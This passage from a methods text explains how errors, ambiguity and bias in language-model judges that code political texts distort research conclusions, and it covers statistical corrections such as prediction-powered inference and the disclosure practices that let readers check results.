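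Keeping the range of views is better when the research question is about those views, as in the survey of which chatbot answers Americans see as slanted. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) accordingly suggests a looser definition of hate for a descriptive project than for one meant to support content moderation. Coders' identities affect their labels, and a majority vote would hide these differences. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that non-Black annotators are more likely than Black annotators to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic.

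Reporting labels by group also prevents the mix of coders from deciding the result. Suppose 60 percent of liberals and 20 percent of conservatives would call the border post dehumanising. In a pool of 327 liberals and 98 conservatives, the numbers that Mendelsohn and Budak recruited, about 51 percent would say "yes", so the majority label would be "yes". In a pool with equal numbers of each, only 40 percent would, so the label would be "no". Reporting the two percentages separately gives readers the same information whichever pool the researcher used.

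The descriptive approach is expensive because a reliable percentage for each group requires many coders per text. Röttger and colleagues point to a project that recruited 641 people but had them rate only 15 texts. Sincere minority views are also hard to tell from careless mistakes when no answer counts as wrong. A model can't replace the coders without further testing. If a judge gives "yes" a probability of 62 percent, only a comparison with real people can show whether that matches the share of any group who would say "yes".

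Röttger and colleagues do not consider either approach better in general. They warn that failing to choose between them produces labels that neither follow one definition nor represent a known range of opinion.

### Validating a judge when several labels are defensible

Even a single rater may find more than one answer reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine what happens when a validation study makes such a rater choose one. They compare the usual forced choice with a "response set", where the rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply.

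In a hypothetical example, 100 people read the border post. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 50 would accept either. The forced-choice result depends on which answer those 50 pick.

| How the 50 undecided people choose | Forced "yes" | Forced "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "No" nine times out of ten | 35 | 65 |
| "Yes" nine times out of ten | 75 | 25 |

The majority label flips although nobody has changed their view of the post. With response sets, 80 of the 100 people would accept "yes" and 70 would accept "no", so each label would be acceptable to most of them. A standard validation would count one of them as an error. It could also favour a judge that happens to choose between acceptable labels as people do when forced to pick one, even if another judge better identifies which labels people find reasonable.

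Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences with five commercial language models that rated the toxicity of texts from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The judge selected by a common validation method performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by their method. This figure comes from one task, and they present it as how large the loss can be, so it isn't typical of political coding. Their performance measures included how often a judge and people would make the same decision to allow or suppress a text, and how far the judge's estimate of the share of toxic texts was from the people's.

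Existing datasets usually contain only forced choices. To recover response sets from them, a researcher has to estimate how people choose when they would accept both answers, and the result depends on that estimate. Asking a sample of coders for their response sets makes the estimate unnecessary. A researcher can also add a "maybe" label and tell coders to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

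### Ambiguity-aware bounds

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 1,000 posts are dehumanising and 200 of them remain ambiguous under the final codebook. Halterman and Keith limit their own analysis to tasks where a complete codebook gives every text one correct label. Nakamura and colleagues, who think some ambiguity will usually remain, propose reporting a range:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-A_i)Y_i \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[(1-A_i)Y_i + A_i\big]$$

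Here θ is the share of positive posts and *N* is the number of posts. *A*ᵢ is 1 if post *i* is ambiguous and 0 if clear, and *Y*ᵢ is 1 if its label is "yes" and 0 if "no". The lower end counts every ambiguous post as a "no", and the upper end counts every one as a "yes".

If 240 of the 800 clear posts are dehumanising, the share among all 1,000 posts lies between 24 percent (counting none of the 200 ambiguous posts) and 44 percent (counting all of them). A judge that had to choose might label 150 of the ambiguous posts "yes", giving a total of 39 percent with no sign that 24 percent was equally defensible. The range supports the claim that more than a fifth of the posts are dehumanising, but not that more than a third are.

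Reading all 1,000 posts for ambiguity would defeat the purpose of using a model, so Nakamura and colleagues combine disagreement among several models with a smaller human check. Suppose the models disagree enough to flag 150 posts as ambiguous. The researcher then reads a random 100 of the 1,000 posts and finds 20 ambiguous ones, but the models flagged only 15 in that sample. The shortfall of five in 100 implies about 50 more among all 1,000, which raises the estimate from 150 to 200. The same correction applies to both ends of the range. The human check accounts for ambiguous posts that all the models read the same way.

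Marking a clear post as ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary, but missing an ambiguous post can make it too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend treating a post as ambiguous whenever the researcher can't rule out a defensible alternative label. The basic formula also assumes that the labels on clear posts are correct, though they relax this assumption in an extension. If the judge wrongly answered "no" on 40 of the 800 clear posts and made no other errors, both ends of the range would be four percentage points too low.

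The researchers themselves decide which posts are ambiguous by comparing each one with the definition they intended. The range therefore covers doubt about how to apply that definition, but not disagreement about which definition to use. Two researchers whose codebooks differ only in the rule on borderline verbs would give the border post opposite labels, and neither would mark it as ambiguous.

Politics can also affect which readings a researcher considers defensible. Suppose one researcher thinks that 100 of the 200 ambiguous posts are obviously dehumanising, and another thinks the same 100 obviously are not. The first would report a range of 34 to 44 percent and the second a range of 24 to 34 percent. Both ranges are narrower than the original 24 to 44 percent, and they overlap only at 34 percent. A project could instead have people with opposing politics mark the posts separately, and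 treat a post as ambiguous if either side is unsure or the two sides label it differently. In this example, that would restore the original range.

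## From coding errors to wrong conclusions

A judge makes mistakes even on posts with only one defensible label. The harm to a study depends on both how many posts the judge mislabels and which ones.

In this constructed example, two parties each publish 1,000 posts, of which 200 are hostile. The judge finds 95 percent of each party's hostile posts, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of party A's other posts and 8 percent of party B's as hostile.

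| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | 200 | 200 |
| Hostile posts the judge flags | 190 | 190 |
| Other posts the judge flags | 8 | 64 |
| Share of all posts flagged | 19.8% | 25.4% |

The judge labels 95.4 percent of the posts correctly, and alpha between its labels and the correct ones is 0.86, which meets the usual standard for firm conclusions. Yet party B looks more hostile by 5.6 points, a gap that would be highly significant in a standard test (*p* of about 0.003). Collecting more posts would only make the false finding look more certain. The judge might be reacting to the party's name, or B's politicians may often use military metaphors that the judge mistakes for hostility. A comparison of two periods can go wrong in the same way if slang changes, and so can a comparison of two chatbots if the judge favours one.

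Coding errors distort a comparison between parties less when the error rates are the same for both. A judge that finds 90 percent of hostile posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others reduces a true gap of 10 points to about 8.5, because it multiplies the gap by 0.90 − 0.05, but it doesn't create a gap where none exists. Each party's rate is still wrong, since a party with 10 percent hostile posts would appear to have 13.5 percent.

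A more accurate judge can therefore produce a worse estimate. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 medical records to estimate how much a drug raised the risk of a side effect. The true effect was 1.0 on the scale of their regression.

| Simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects among treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
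| Misses more side effects among untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

They also had eight open models recode news from Russian state television. A 2019 study using crowd workers' labels had found that the broadcaster linked Russian officials to good economic news more than to bad. Some models' labels gave the same result, but labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite. The finding therefore depends on the choice of coder, though the reversal doesn't establish which coders were wrong, because crowd workers also make mistakes.

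### How often conclusions change

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured this using 37 coding tasks from published social science, 13 million labels from 18 models, and 2,361 hypotheses. "Hacking" here means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

Each hypothesis compared two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues ran the same regression with human labels and with a model's labels, and counted three kinds of wrong conclusion.

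| Error | Human labels | Model's labels | Rate for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | No significant difference | Significant difference | 26.3% |
| Missed effect | Significant difference | No significant difference | 31.7% |
| Reversed effect | Significant difference | Significant difference the other way | 4.3% |

The false-positive rate is a share of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference, and the other two rates are shares of those for which they did. The headline figure, the sum of the three rates divided by two, is 31 percent for the best models and 50 percent for the smallest. It is therefore the average of the error rates for these two groups of hypotheses, not a share of all 2,361. It also leaves out errors in the size of a difference. When GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size was still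 off by about 40 percent on average.

Random noise alone probably can't explain the false positives. When the researchers assigned labels at random, they found a significant difference for only 8 percent of the hypotheses that had none. For several models and tasks, the models' errors also led to more wrong conclusions than the same amount of random error would have. Both results suggest that the models often made more errors on one group than on the other.

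The definition can count nearly identical results as an error. If human labels give a *p*-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, the model has "missed" an effect. False positives were most common near the 0.05 threshold, where their rate approached 70 percent, but errors remained frequent far from it, so borderline cases explain only some of them. By removing texts on which human coders disagreed, the researchers also made the test easier than a real study, which would have to code those texts.

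The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for some models on political ideology and issue framing. On one task, even a highly accurate model, with an F1 of 0.96, had a 16 percent risk.

Deliberate manipulation was easy. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, this was still possible for 70 percent. A reader who sees only the chosen combination can't tell whether the researcher tried 30 others first.

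### Evidence from newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026, with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, the models classified each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or an AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the correct share of AI-written reviews was zero.

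In 23 cases, none of them from the five newest models, a model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written. But a few months earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had labelled 11 to 13 percent of the reviews as AI-written when it received ten at a time, and none when it received one at a time.

In the other task, the models compared food diaries for two consecutive days and decided which day was lower in calories. The second day should have been chosen half the time. Several of the newest models chose it at least 53 percent of the time under some settings, which the study counted as a false effect. But with 100 pairs, the rate must reach 59 percent to be significant on a conventional test, and only two results did, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These findings are encouraging about recent models, but neither task calls for a political judgement.

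In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) had three models and a new team of three research assistants recode messages from three published experiments, a comparison that Baumann and colleagues lacked. The models' combined labels agreed slightly more with the new team's labels (kappa of 0.75) than the new team's labels did with the original ones (0.68). The models' labels also largely reproduced the original conclusions, for example that pairs of players reached efficient outcomes more often after one of them had made a promise.

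Some details failed to replicate because the models misread shorthand that players had invented during the experiment. Explaining the shorthand in the prompt fixed this, but the researchers needed human coding to find the problem. The better results overall may also reflect the choice of hypotheses. The main findings of three papers are likely to involve larger effects than a typical comparison among the 2,361, and Baumann and colleagues found that the risk of a wrong conclusion falls as effects get larger.

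### Correcting a judge with a human-coded sample

A researcher can estimate a judge's errors from a random sample of texts that people have also coded, then subtract them. Suppose a judge flags 12 percent of 10,000 chatbot answers as politically biased. People code a random 500 of them without seeing the judge's labels. Measured against the people's labels, the judge has 25 false alarms and 10 misses. The corrected estimate removes the false alarms and adds the misses:

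$$0.12 - \frac{25}{500} + \frac{10}{500} = 0.09$$

The judge was right on 93 percent of the sample but overstated the rate of bias by a third. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.07 - 0.03^2}{500}} \approx 0.024$$

The first fraction accounts for the uncertainty from having only a sample of 10,000 of the answers the chatbot might write. The second accounts for the uncertainty from estimating the correction on only 500 answers. In the second fraction, 0.07 is the judge's error rate and 0.03 is the size of the correction. The estimate is therefore 9 percent, give or take about 2.4 points.

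This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023), which combines a few trusted labels with many from a model. The method gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. A poor judge makes the interval wider but does not push it towards the wrong answer.

In the example, the judge hardly helps. If it flagged 60 of the 500 sampled answers, in line with its overall rate, then people flagged 45. Those 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 9 percent, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. *PPI++* (2023) refines the method by giving the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. Here it would give them about half weight, which narrows the margin to about 2.0 points. A judge with only five false alarms and five misses would give a margin of about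 1.4 points even at full weight. People would have to code about 1,700 answers to match that without a judge.

Comparisons between groups need a separate correction for each group. In the example of the two parties, false alarms exceed misses by 2.6 percent of all posts. Subtracting 2.6 points from both parties would leave the false gap of 5.6 points unchanged. Correcting each party's figure for its own errors brings both back to 20 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that a researcher who applies one set of error rates to every chatbot has to justify doing so.

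Prediction-powered inference also works for regressions, which can compare many groups at once. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a similar method for social scientists. In one of their simulations, labels that were 90 percent accurate produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with a corrected value:

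$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

Here *ĝ*ᵢ is the predicted label, which in the simplest version is the judge's label. *Y*ᵢ is the human label, *R*ᵢ is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they didn't, and *π*ᵢ is the probability that the text entered the human sample. With 500 of 10,000 answers sampled, *π*ᵢ is 0.05, so each correction counts 20 times. Correcting the judge's 1,200 flags gives 1,200 + 20 × (10 − 25) = 900, or 9 percent of the answers, as before. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected values.

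Baumann and colleagues found that these corrections brought false positives down to about the level that human labels alone achieve, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than an uncorrected mix of human and model labels did. This is because corrected confidence intervals are wider, so fewer effects reach significance. On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used a model. A researcher should therefore work out in advance how many human labels the study needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this and warns that treating a model's labels as human labels leads to samples that are too small.

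### What the correction assumes

The people must code a random sample. If the researcher sends them only the answers that look difficult, the judge's error rate will be higher in the sample than in the whole collection. Answers can have different chances of selection, as long as the researcher knows those chances and none is zero. For example, people could code one in five flagged answers and one in 50 of the rest, and the researcher would weight each correction accordingly. As in a reliability test, the sample should exclude answers that the researcher used to tune the prompt.

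The human labels also have to define what the researcher wants to measure. The correction moves the estimate to the rate these coders would have found if they had coded everything, so any mistakes or political leanings they share remain in the estimate. For this reason, Baranski and colleagues treat human coding as an imperfect signal of the truth. They show that a judge can match the coders well and still lead to different conclusions.

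Disputed labels can change an estimate by more than its margin of error. Suppose a second panel, with different politics, codes the same 500 answers and calls 70 of them biased, where the first panel called 45 biased. The corrected estimate rises from 9 to 14 percent. Each estimate has a margin of roughly two and a half percentage points, but neither margin accounts for the panels' disagreement. Coding more answers would narrow both margins, but the estimates would still differ. The researcher can report an estimate for each panel, or use ambiguity-aware bounds if the panels share a definition and differ only on unclear cases. Averaging the two estimates would give 11.5 percent, which neither panel's labels support.

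### Estimating a judge's bias together with the result

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, take a different approach. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, they built a statistical model that evaluates the graders and the chatbots at the same time. Its main equation is

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{grader, system}}$$

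where *φ* is the underlying rating of an answer. The model also estimates cutpoints that divide this continuous scale into the grades that people and judges actually give, such as 1 to 10. The grader term measures severity, meaning how harsh or lenient a grader is with everyone. The system term measures how well a chatbot scores across graders, which is usually what the researcher wants to know. The last term measures how far a grader favours or penalises one particular chatbot.

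If people give two chatbots an average of 7 each for even-handedness, and a judge gives them 6 and 4, the judge is on average two points harsher than people and favours the first chatbot by two points. If the judge graded both chatbots, its harshness alone would not affect the comparison between them, but its favouritism would. Because the statistical model estimates the judge's bias and the difference between the chatbots together, uncertainty about the bias carries over into the comparison. With many graders, the model can also estimate the average difference between people and judges while allowing individual graders to vary.

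The model can also help explain a low alpha. In one example, alpha among the graders was below zero, but it rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated severity. The graders had mostly disagreed about how generous to be, which a researcher can fix more easily than a disagreement about which answers are better.

All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't measure bias in real judges. The model can't show which grader is right, so the researcher still needs human grades, or some other standard, to call one biased. Its results also depend on including the right terms, such as answer length. Without that term, a preference for long answers can look like a preference for the chatbot that writes them.

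### What readers need in order to check the result

Baumann and colleagues recommend releasing both human and model labels, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* includes a checklist for reporting corrections. The table combines these recommendations with what the examples above require.

| What to disclose | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| The codebook, full prompt, model version, settings and number of texts per request | Whether a different coder could repeat the work |
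| Every model and prompt tried, and how the researcher chose among them | Whether the choice could have produced the finding |
| Whether each figure is raw or corrected, and by what method | Whether the judge's errors are still in it |
| How the researcher drew the human sample, its size, and who coded it | Whether the correction applies to the whole collection, and whose definition it reflects |
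| False alarms and misses for each party, period or chatbot | Whether uneven errors could explain a difference |
| Confidence intervals, and which sources of uncertainty they include | Whether they allow for the small human sample |
| The main result with other capable judges | Whether it depends on one model |
| Both sets of labels for every text, with the analysis code | Whether the calculations are right |

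Registering the plan in advance is a weaker safeguard than usual, because a researcher can run a public model many times before registering anything. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the prompt, the analysis and a list of eligible model families, then using the first eligible model released afterwards. When they tried this, six of the seven settings that had produced a false effect with the previous model no longer did so with the new one. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days. But the researcher can't test the new model's coding in advance, so people still have to code a random sample after the model has run.

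*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) points out that companies also retire their models. Even without the judge, readers who have the texts and both sets of labels can recompute the correction, or recruit coders with different politics to code a new random sample.
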